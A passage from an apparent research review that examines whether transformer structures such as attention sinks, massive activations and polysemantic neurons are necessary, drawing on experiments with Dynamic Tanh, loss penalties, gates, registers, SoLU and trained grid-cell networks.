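### The conflict over Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh is a harder case because it takes away the means of rescaling along with the outliers. A Dynamic Tanh model that performs well would show that language models don't need rescaling at their normalization steps at all. Shangwen Sun and colleagues appear to have trained one, but Qiu and colleagues could not:

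| Model | Learning rate | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 0.001 | – | Training diverged |
| Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention, gate after each tanh | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

The paper reports that Dynamic Tanh does worse by 0.259, but that figure compares it with the RMSNorm model that has gated attention. It does worse than the ordinary model by 0.252, which is still about four times what Shangwen Sun and colleagues gained from doubling their training data.

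Gates closed almost all of the gap. Part of the improvement from gated attention may come from the higher learning rate it allowed. The effect of the gates after tanh is easier to interpret because the learning rate stayed the same. They lowered the loss by 0.072, twelve times as much as the corresponding gates after RMSNorm. This is the best evidence in the paper that Dynamic Tanh lacks something RMSNorm provides, although a model with a higher loss also has more room to improve.

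Zhu and colleagues' original results agree with those of Shangwen Sun and colleagues. These are the three setups:

| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion | 7 to 70 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 32 to 80 |
| Entries per hidden state | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,096 to about 8,192 |
| Training tokens | 100 billion stated, 10 billion by the listed steps | 120 billion | 200 billion |
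| Learning rate, RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 | 0.0003 or 0.00015 |
| Learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 or 0.00015 |
| Change in loss with Dynamic Tanh | About −0.01 | +0.252 | 0 to +0.01 |

Depth doesn't explain the difference, although Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, argue that Dynamic Tanh is fragile in deep networks because it bounds each block's input but not the values that accumulate in the residual stream. The model that did badly had the fewest layers, and Zhu and colleagues' 80-layer model did as well with Dynamic Tanh as with RMSNorm. Small size alone is also unlikely to be the cause. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and found a loss of 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh and 2.94 with LayerNorm.

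The learning rates are a more promising explanation. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates for Dynamic Tanh, and training converged only at the lowest, 0.0005, so the best rate may lie below the range they tested. That rate also made Dynamic Tanh's training steps about a ninth the size of the baseline's. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues cut their own baseline's learning rate to a quarter, its loss rose by 0.16 nats with the normalization unchanged. Some of the 0.252 may therefore come from slow training. An RMSNorm model trained at 0.0005 would show how much, but Qiu and colleagues don't report one.

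Instability at high learning rates could still count against Dynamic Tanh. If RMSNorm tolerates a higher rate and learns more as a result, comparing each method at its best rate should include that benefit. Shangwen Sun and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 for both methods, where Dynamic Tanh is stable. But doubling the rate improved their RMSNorm baseline only from 10.1 to 10.0, which equals the Dynamic Tanh result, so RMSNorm had little to gain from a higher rate in their setup.

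A low learning rate doesn't always close the gap. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained billion-parameter Llama-style models using AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0003 and three seeds for each method. After 1,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, the loss was 4.201 with Dynamic Tanh and 3.883 with RMSNorm. With Muon, the gap was 0.22. These runs were very short, and the gap might shrink with more training.

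The starting value of $\alpha$ may matter as much. Zhu and colleagues found that 0.5 works well for most kinds of model, but that large language models need careful tuning. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, the best starting values were 0.8 in attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere. For 2,048 entries, they were 1.0 and 0.5. Abouzeid used this width, as did Qiu and colleagues, but Abouzeid's starting values were 0.5 and 0.3. Zhu and colleagues also had to multiply the token embeddings by a learned number that starts at $\sqrt{d}$, because otherwise the activations were too small early on and the model was hard to train.

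Neither of the 2026 papers that disagree reports its starting values of $\alpha$ or mentions the extra multiplier. Jiachen Zhu, the lead author of the Dynamic Tanh paper, also co-wrote Shangwen Sun's paper, so that group probably used the tuned recipe. If Qiu and colleagues used the default, the gap they found could be largely due to a poor starting point.

A single run with Dynamic Tanh is also risky evidence, because the result can depend heavily on the seed. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026), two of six small Llama-style models with Dynamic Tanh never got far below their starting loss. Verma traced the failures to the SwiGLU feed-forward block, which both 2026 groups also used. With a different block, all three seeds trained normally. Such a failure leaves the loss at about 7.4, so the model that reached 2.216 did not fail this way.

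Most plausibly, Dynamic Tanh can match RMSNorm in large language models, but only with a training recipe that suits it. The Outlier Protected block from He and colleagues, which also drops the normalization before each block, also supports this. One difference remains unexplained. Qiu and colleagues treat their Dynamic Tanh model as having no rescaling in attention either, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues found sinks in 61% of the heads in their own model. Qiu and colleagues don't report a sink ratio. If their model formed few sinks, that would help explain both its high loss and why gated attention helped it so much. Retraining the 2-billion-parameter model with Zhu and colleagues' recipe and measuring its sinks would test this directly.

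## Changing the loss, the targets or the training data

Most of the experiments so far changed how a network computes or learns but kept its task. Researchers can also change what a network is trained to do. If a good language model has no sinks, next-token prediction doesn't require them, whatever change to the setup prevented them. But if sinks disappear because the network has a new task, the old task may still require them. Such an experiment can, however, show which part of the old task made sinks useful.

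Penalizing the structure itself changes the training loss, but researchers still judge the finished network by the original loss or accuracy. A penalized network that lacks the structure and performs as well as an ordinary one is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the task requires the structure.

### How a penalty works

A penalty adds a measure of the structure to the loss:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f) = L(f) + \lambda\,S(f)$$

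Here $L$ is the task loss, $S$ is the amount of the structure in network $f$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ rewards the structure. $S$ has to change smoothly with the weights so that training can use its gradient. Sink mass would meet this requirement, but the sink ratio would not, because it counts heads above a threshold.

A strong penalty can favor a network that is worse at the task. If $f_0$ has the lowest task loss and $f_\lambda$ has the lowest total, then

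$$L(f_\lambda) - L(f_0) \le \lambda\,\big(S(f_0) - S(f_\lambda)\big)$$

For example, if a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers $S$ from 0.35 to 0.22, the task loss can rise by up to 0.13 even when training works perfectly. A rise within this limit means that having so little of the structure hurts performance, but a network with slightly more of it might do as well as the original. Researchers therefore need to try several values of $\lambda$.

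### Class-selective neurons

Many units in image-recognition networks respond mainly to one class of picture, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such units. They measured the selectivity of a unit by

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favorite class, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average for all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The penalty was the mean over all layers except the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

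They trained 20 seeds at each penalty strength. In ResNet18, a common image network, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At $\lambda = 3$, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original, and only stronger penalties lowered it. In a smaller network, ResNet20, reducing selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% lowered accuracy by about 2%. A third network, similar to the older VGG16, was more sensitive, and its accuracy fell significantly even at $\lambda = 0.1$. Even so, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered its accuracy by only about 1%.

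Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at every strength, down to about 25% at $\lambda = -5$, so the improvement didn't come merely from adding a term to the loss. But the accuracies are for pictures outside the training set, so the improvement might still have come from less overfitting rather than from removing something harmful.

A penalty on the selectivity of individual units may also shift selectivity into combinations of units instead of removing it. Suppose one unit averages 3 for cats and 2 for everything else, while another averages 2 for every class. Their selectivities are only 0.2 and 0, but the first minus the second responds only to cats. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They compared whole layers with a method that ignores rotations, and found that penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another. They also searched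 for the combination of units with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum fell as the penalty grew.

However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using what those layers provide. The experiment shows that networks can classify pictures well without highly selective individual units, though they still need class information somewhere in the network.

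Earlier ablation studies of these units had given conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if many units share a property, removing any one of them may have little effect even when the property is essential. Penalizing the property in all the units at once avoids this problem.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

A similar experiment on BERT gave a less clear answer because performance fell. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. For example, one head might attend from a noun to its adjective in a phrase like "ugly nests". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by how often a simple rule based on the attention weights identifies the word that a given word modifies.

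In ordinary training, this measure rose abruptly as the loss fell steeply. Accuracy then improved on BLiMP, a test of whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. This order suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but both could also depend on something else.

To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the loss to

$$L(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

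where $D(x_i)$ contains the words that modify word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. They suppressed the structure with $\lambda = 0.001$ and promoted it with a negative $\lambda$. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
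| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models with the structure suppressed scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.50, so they kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong a claim given the scores in the table. They acknowledge that the models eventually represent some of the grammar in other ways.

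The penalty may also have removed more than the structure, because it applies to any strong attention between grammatically related words, whatever the head does with it. Those words are often the most useful for guessing a hidden word, so the higher loss could come from reduced access to nearby context rather than from the absence of specialized heads.

The strength of the penalty matters too. A text has 512 tokens and each word modifies at most one other, so the penalty can reach about 0.5 at this strength. The loss rose by 0.25, which is within the limit from the earlier formula. It took tests at several strengths to show that networks could lose most of their class selectivity without performing worse, and similar tests might show the same here.

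Promoting syntactic attention during training didn't help either. The resulting models had a much higher loss and did no better on BLiMP. Among normally trained models with different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention didn't correlate with ability.

### When the penalty applies

The bottom row of the table shows that timing can reverse a penalty's effect. When the penalty lasted for only the first 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss was slightly lower. But Chen and colleagues picked 3,000 steps as the best of several durations using the same loss that the table reports, so the small advantage in loss is probably overstated. It also stopped being significant with longer training.

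Longer suppression had lasting effects. Around step 6,000, the suppressed models' loss fell abruptly, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the start of a different strategy. Models whose penalty ended during this transition did worst on every measure. Ending the penalty later did less damage, but the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

After the penalty ended, these models had the same loss function, architecture and data as ordinary BERT, but they did not reach the same solution. A retrained network may therefore lack a structure and perform badly because of what happened early in training, even if its final setup allows good solutions both with and without the structure.

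The same history can make ablation results misleading. Chen and colleagues compare some structures to the human tailbone, suggesting that they may be useful early in training and unnecessary later, even though removing them still does damage.

### Predicting only after a long context

Changing which predictions count toward the loss is a different kind of intervention, because it changes the task. Shangwen Sun and colleagues noticed that heads with sinks attend mainly to nearby tokens when they aren't attending to the sink. They suspected that sinks help a model ignore distant text when only the last few words matter. If so, a model trained only to predict tokens after a long context should form fewer sinks.

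They retrained their 7-billion-parameter baseline, computing the loss only over a range of token positions. With the range 1,024 to 4,096, for example, the model still reads the first 1,023 tokens, but its predictions there don't affect the loss.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
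| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Changing the maximum length hardly affected the sink ratio. Leaving out the first 1,023 positions reduced the ratio from 46.0% to 13.0%. Perplexity stayed the same, but the largest activation grew tenfold. The group concludes that sinks are a byproduct of training on short contexts.

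The sink measurement weakens this conclusion. The sink ratio comes from 64-token texts for every model, but the models in the bottom four rows never had a loss at those positions. In the last layer, attention from such a position doesn't affect any prediction included in the loss. In earlier layers, it affects those predictions only through later tokens that attend to that position. The low ratios show that few heads form sinks when attending from positions without a loss. The same heads might still attend to the first token from position 2,000. Measuring attention from positions with a loss would settle this.

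The equal perplexities are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which positions they cover. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, since more text comes before them. If the long-context model's perplexity covers only positions after 1,023, its 10.1 is a weaker result than the baseline's 10.1 over the whole text.

Part of the fall in the sink ratio to 1.2% probably came from the model having fewer predictions to learn from. The range from 2,048 to 4,096 contains half as many positions as the baseline's. Extending it to 6,144 restored the number of positions and moved both the perplexity and the sink ratio closer to those of the model trained from 1,024 to 5,120.

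The tenfold activations are a more robust result, because they show that massive activations don't need short-context training.

### The SinkProbe pilot

Rizwan and colleagues changed the loss in a similar way in September 2026. They tested SinkProbe, a set of measurements for sinks, activations and retrieval, on their eight-layer, million-parameter models, whose sinks varied a lot between seeds.

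Each training text had 96 tokens and contained four key–value pairs scattered among filler symbols. Each text ended with a question about one key, and the model had to return its value. The filler was a repeating random pattern of 24 symbols, with half the positions then replaced at random. The main loss covered only the answer, and an additional next-token loss with a weight of 0.3 covered the whole text.

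The control removed this additional loss and changed nothing else. The group also trained three other architectures with both parts of the loss. Each row is an average over three seeds at the training length:

| Model | Sink mass | Sink mass in worst layer | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, loss everywhere | 0.316 | 0.633 | 74.9 | 32.0% |
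| Softmax, loss on the answer only | 0.049 | 0.067 | 26.2 | 33.3% |
| Softmax with a gate | 0.261 | 0.490 | 36.2 | 28.1% |
| Mostly linear attention | 0.183 | 0.233 | 97.9 | 6.0% |
| Mostly linear, attention residuals | 0.202 | 0.251 | 38.9 | 5.7% |

When the loss covered only the answer, the three seeds had sink masses of 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050. Uniform attention would give 0.044, so these models had almost no sink.

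Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to the number of positions at which a head has to produce useful output. Random filler often gives the head nothing relevant to attend to, so a model that has to predict at every position needs a no-op more often than one that has to answer only one question. This fits Ran-Milo's proof, in which the sink arises because the correct output is zero at nearly every position.

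The group expresses high confidence in the result, but three seeds are too few to justify it when results vary so much between seeds. Pairing the seeds gives a mean difference of 0.267 with a standard error of 0.113. The difference is 2.4 standard errors, below the 2.92 required for a one-sided test with three pairs. It is fairly certain that the control forms almost no sinks, but uncertain how large a sink the ordinary model normally forms.

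The control also changed the amount of training. Over 1,500 steps with 16 texts each, it learned from 24,000 answers, while the ordinary model learned from the same answers plus more than two million next-token predictions. Sinks take time to form, so the control might have developed one with more training. The sink mass is also an average over all positions after the first, and in the control all but one of those positions had no loss. The long-context experiment has the same weakness.

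The models' equal retrieval accuracy doesn't resolve these doubts, because neither did much better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four values. The sinks did not help at this level of accuracy, but they might matter for a model that solves the task.

The sink depends on both the objective and the architecture, because changing either can be enough to remove it. The paper also attributes the sink to the objective and "not the architecture", but experiments with sigmoid attention and gates removed most of the sinks by changing only the architecture and keeping the next-token objective.

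### Why the gate had little effect

The gate reduced the average sink mass in these small models by much less than the difference between seeds, but a similar gate removed most of the sink in the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu, Wang and colleagues.

The average gate values suggest why the sink persisted in the small model. They were 0.686 in the small model and 0.116 in the large one, so the small model's gates stayed mostly open. The large-scale control gate, which could not fall below one half, averaged 0.653 and also left the sink nearly intact. The pilot therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result. It shows that adding a gate isn't enough to remove the sink if training is too short or the model is too small for the gate to learn to close.

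The gate did halve the largest activation. The models with mostly linear attention are less informative because they scored below the 8.3% expected from guessing at random among the 12 possible values. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to a correction step they left out of their simplified linear layers. Attention residuals, which replace the running sum over layers with a weighted average of earlier outputs, lowered the largest activation by 60%. Part of that reduction is guaranteed, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest input.

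### Grid cells and networks that navigate

A long dispute in neuroscience shows how much can depend on the target a network learns to output. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire when an animal is at any of many places forming a hexagonal lattice. They help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, typically fire at one or a few places.

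Several groups trained recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence step by step, to path integrate, and found units that resembled grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) state in the highlights of *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". This seems to imply that path integration requires grid cells.

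Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training over 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, optimizers, seeds and targets. The networks received velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to output the current position in some encoding. A network passed if its position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry.

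Most networks learned to path integrate, but few had grid cells even by this lenient standard. Grid cells did not emerge when the targets were Cartesian or polar coordinates, or when each output unit had to respond with a Gaussian bump around its own place. They appeared when the bump had a suppressed ring around it, but only for particular versions of that shape.

Some networks learned to path integrate in this arena without grid cells, so the task of path integration there does not require them. Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the target was encoded, which is a different part of the task.

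### How the target produces a lattice

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why the ring matters. The network needs hidden activity from which one layer of weights can produce the target. To do this efficiently, it should represent the spatial waves that are strongest in the targets. Take a target with a central bump of height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, minus a wider bump of height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. In two dimensions, a wave with spatial frequency $k$ has an amplitude proportional to

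$$\tilde p(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

and its strength in the correlations between positions is $\tilde p(k)^2$.

1. Without the second bump, the strength is greatest at $k = 0$, which is a constant with no repeating pattern.
2. Suppose the widths are 12 and 24 centimetres and the central bump is four times as high. The two terms cancel at $k = 0$, and the strongest waves are about 78 centimetres long.
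3. Waves of this length can run in any direction. Three of them at 60-degree angles add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the theory predicts this combination when activations can't be negative.
4. If the two bumps are equally high, the wider one dominates and the strongest component is again the constant.

The fourth case mattered in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described the target as a difference of two equally high Gaussians, but the papers' code used a difference of softmaxes. Each softmax sums to one, so the two parts nearly cancel, as in the second case. When the group trained networks on the target the papers described, no grids formed.

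Meeting the theory's conditions didn't guarantee grids either. In a dense search within the predicted range, one network formed grids as good as those produced with the softmax target, but two others that differed only in their random seeds did not. The width of the target bump also set the grid spacing, so the spacing couldn't count as a prediction about the brain. When the group gave the target units several bumps of various sizes, as real place cells have, the networks still estimated position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

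### The reply and later tests

Sorscher and colleagues had themselves varied the target in three architectures:

| Target bump | Constraint on the network | Pattern in hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, no surrounding ring | None | Square lattice |
| With a suppressed ring | None | Irregular, almost periodic |
| With a suppressed ring | No negative values | Hexagonal lattice |

One of these architectures takes place-cell activity as its input and doesn't path integrate, yet it produced the same patterns. The paper's results therefore support the view that the target's shape and the constraint produce the hexagons. The short summary calls both "essential", but the highlight mentions only the constraint.

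The disagreement continued over how special the target has to be. In a reply, the Sorscher group objected to the charge of hidden fine-tuning and argued that its theory already covered the findings. It also released code in which plain Gaussian targets produced square lattices. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) responds to that reply.

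That code used a more complex network and randomly switched off half of the grid-like units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced this dropout, or changed the learning rate or the optimizer, the lattices vanished but path integration remained accurate. They also tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres in the simpler networks. Most of the resulting units had lower grid scores than smoothed random noise.

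The groups also disagreed about how precisely the ring-shaped target must be tuned. The reply showed grids for bump widths between 11 and 13 centimetres, whereas the original sweep covered 8 to 20. The reply's networks were also larger, with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider sweep with networks of that size, the grids were still sensitive to bump width.

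The theory predicts that forbidding negative activations will favor hexagonal lattices over square ones. In Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, doing so raised the scores for both but raised the square scores more, which counts against this part of the theory.

Even a network that reproduced grid cells perfectly would not show what the brain optimizes, because different losses can have the same solution. One loss can also have several solutions, and a trained network may reach a different one from the brain's. Moving around a small arena is also less demanding than what an animal does. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that grids might emerge more reliably from a task that also required the network to represent a very large range of positions and resist errors.

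### What path integration adds

In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue that path integration may still be responsible for part of the grid-cell system. They consider the need for tuned parameters a minor objection, since the brain could have those parameters. They find the unrealistic targets a more serious problem, because a plain Gaussian fits measured place cells better than one with a suppressed ring.

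They then ask which objective accounts for which property. Real grid cells come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but the orientations in the ring-target models fall into two clusters 30 degrees apart, a pattern not seen in experiments. Adding path integration aligns the lattices.

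The reason is that shifted copies make movement easy to compute. Wherever the animal is, if one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice lies one step further north. If each cell instead fired at its own irregular set of places, the network would have to learn separately how each combination of active cells changes with each step.

Most of the trained networks form only one module, whereas animals have several with different spacings. According to Dorrell and Whittington, several modules appear only when path integration is combined with an objective that allows nonlinear decoding of position and with biological constraints such as low, nonnegative firing rates. Theories of this kind still don't fully explain related cells that respond to both a lattice of positions and the direction the animal is facing.

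## What to conclude when the structure disappears

If a network performs well without a structure, the task doesn't require that structure. This conclusion covers only the setups the researcher compared and the performance they measured. The structure may still have mattered in the original network. For example, LLaMA2-7B collapses when researchers zero its massive activations, even though other models do well without such activations. The task may also still require the function the structure served, since the new network may perform it in another way.

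If a retrained network scores well and the structure seems to be gone, it can still be wrong to conclude that the task doesn't require the structure. The structure may still exist somewhere nobody measured, or the new network may be worse in a way that the main score doesn't reflect.

### Another mechanism for the same job

In functional substitution, the structure disappears because the changed setup performs the structure's function by another means. Gates on attention are the standard example, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues interpret their gate results this way. To recognize a substitution, a researcher has to know what function the structure served, and one change to attention can affect several functions.

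Wang distinguishes two things that ordinary softmax attention has no direct way to do. Abstention means that a head reads nothing. Noise filtering means that a head reads a token but suppresses its value vector if the content is mostly irrelevant. An attention sink provides only abstention, but a gate on the value vectors provides some of both. If $g_j$ is a gate value between 0 and 1 that depends only on $v_j$, the head's output is

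$$Z_i \sum_j b_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{g_j\,a_{ij}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_m g_m\,a_{im}$$

Suppose a head gives two tokens equal weight, and their gate values are 1 and 0.1. Then $Z_i$ is 0.55, and the new weights $b_{ij}$ are 0.91 and 0.09. The gate has filtered out most of the second token, but it has also cut the total weight almost in half, which resembles partial abstention.

To separate the two effects, Wang trained models with a learned sink logit, which provides only abstention, with a value gate, and with both. These are the reductions in loss compared with ordinary attention, in nats, averaged over three seeds:

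| Parameters | Sink logit | Value gate | Both | Gain from adding the gate to the sink logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | – | 0.0193 | 0.0089 |

Abstention accounts for most of the combined gain at 10 million parameters, but by 124 million, filtering accounts for about half. This matters for counterexamples because a change that removes a structure can also add an unrelated ability. If removing the sink raised a model's loss by 0.005 nats and filtering lowered it by 0.005, the loss would stay the same and the sink would seem to have no value.

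The 124-million-parameter models also show how a substitution can make a measurement misleading. A short value vector at the first token is a common sign of a no-op sink. In the model with only the value gate, that vector had an ordinary length, but the model still had a no-op. The first token received 7.1% of the attention, slightly more than the 6.0% in the ordinary model, and the gate closed on its value, which had the same effect as a short vector.

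### Removing one kind of sink and gaining another

Fesser and colleagues found a larger change in image models. They had earlier distinguished no-op sinks from broadcasting sinks, which add nearly the same vector to every token. They then trained four versions of a large vision transformer without labels. The first had an output gate. The second had a "global pathway", which pools all the tokens into one vector and adds it back to each of them, so that no single token has to do the broadcasting. The third was trained with a penalty that discouraged attention from carrying the part of its output that all tokens share. The fourth combined all three changes.

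A head counts as having a sink if at least 90% of its tokens give at least half of their attention to the same token. Accuracy is that of a linear classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcasting sinks per image | All sinks per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0% |
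| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, but the total number of sinks rose more than eightfold. Counting only no-op sinks would suggest that the gated model has no sinks, while counting every sink would suggest that the gate causes them. The fall in no-op sinks also depends on the counting rule. If every token must give half its attention to the sink, the ordinary model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate has few to remove. The rise in broadcasting sinks, from 0.02 to 1.56, is still clear under that rule.

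One way to check for a substitution is to ablate the suspected substitute in the new network. Fesser and colleagues did this on an artificial task in which a two-layer transformer has to find one token in a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Adding the global pathway didn't remove the sink, since the second layer still gave 70% of its attention to the selected token. Adding the penalty as well reduced this to 0.8%. Removing the second layer's attention output then left the error unchanged at 0.365, while removing that layer's global pathway raised it to 1.654. The task still required broadcasting, but the pathway now did it, with somewhat higher error than the 0.309 achieved with attention alone.

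### Structures that move

Relocation means that the structure has moved to a place or form that the measurement doesn't cover. Vision transformers, which treat small patches of a picture as tokens, provide an example. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that about 2.4% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had final vectors longer than 150, while most were shorter than 100. These outliers were mostly in plain background areas. They held less information than other tokens about their own patch, but more about the whole picture.

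Darcet and colleagues suspected that the model was reusing uninformative patches as working memory. They retrained three kinds of image model with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the picture and that the model discards at the end. The outliers vanished from the patches in all three. Anyone who measured only the patches would conclude that image models don't need outliers.

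But when the researchers measured the registers in DINOv2, they found the long vectors there. The information had moved too. A linear classifier identifying aircraft types from a single token scored 73.3% on outlier patches and 15.5% on normal ones. In a model with one register, it scored 71.1% on the register and 14.5% on the patches. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in the largest DINOv2 model also took over most of the attention sinks, both no-op and broadcasting.

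Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, moved the outliers without retraining. They traced the outliers to a small set of neurons in the early layers of an OpenCLIP model. Zeroing those neurons lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When they instead transferred the neurons' activity to a blank extra token, the image patches had no outliers and accuracy stayed at 71.3%. This network therefore needs its outliers, but they don't have to be in the image patches. Both experiments used the same weights, so differences between training runs can't explain the result.

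The registers may not replace the outlier patches exactly. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that registers correspond more closely to high-level visual concepts, and outlier patches to structure and texture. Ablating the registers' features also disrupted the model's representations much more than ablating the outliers' features. So some of what the outliers did may have been lost or changed when registers replaced them.

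A measure that is too narrow can miss a structure even when researchers look in the right place. Darcet and colleagues treated tokens with long vectors and tokens that draw excessive attention as the same thing. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found that this holds for the largest DINOv2 model but not for the next size down. In that model, some patches drew a great deal of attention although their final vectors had ordinary lengths, so measuring only length would miss them.

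### Structures that change form

A structure can also stay in the same layer but become harder to see. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the activation function in the feed-forward blocks to

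$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

SoLU shrinks a feature less when the feature has a neuron to itself than when it is spread across several. For example, the inputs (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) have equal length, but SoLU turns the 2 into about 1.03 and each 1 into only 0.18.

On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models did only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. With a LayerNorm step added after SoLU, models with up to about 50 billion parameters had nearly the same loss as ordinary ones, usually within 0.01 nats. The share of neurons that a person could explain after a minute or two of looking at examples rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

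This looks like a counterexample to the claim that good language models need so many polysemantic neurons. However, LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, which undoes much of what SoLU does to spread-out features. In the example above, the two vectors have lengths of about 1.03 and 0.37 before LayerNorm and equal lengths after it. Mathematically, the softmax denominator has no effect on the final output at all:

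$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^x)$$

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the spread-out features were getting through as small activations. One of them took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm, especially among weak activations. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which.

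The original measure would have missed these features because it used activations from before LayerNorm and included only the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. The second limitation later made the researchers more pessimistic about the measure. A better test would measure what the next layer receives, over the full range of activations. The experiment shows that a good model can have more neurons whose strongest activations are easy to explain, but not that it can do without superposition.

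### Equal scores that hide differences

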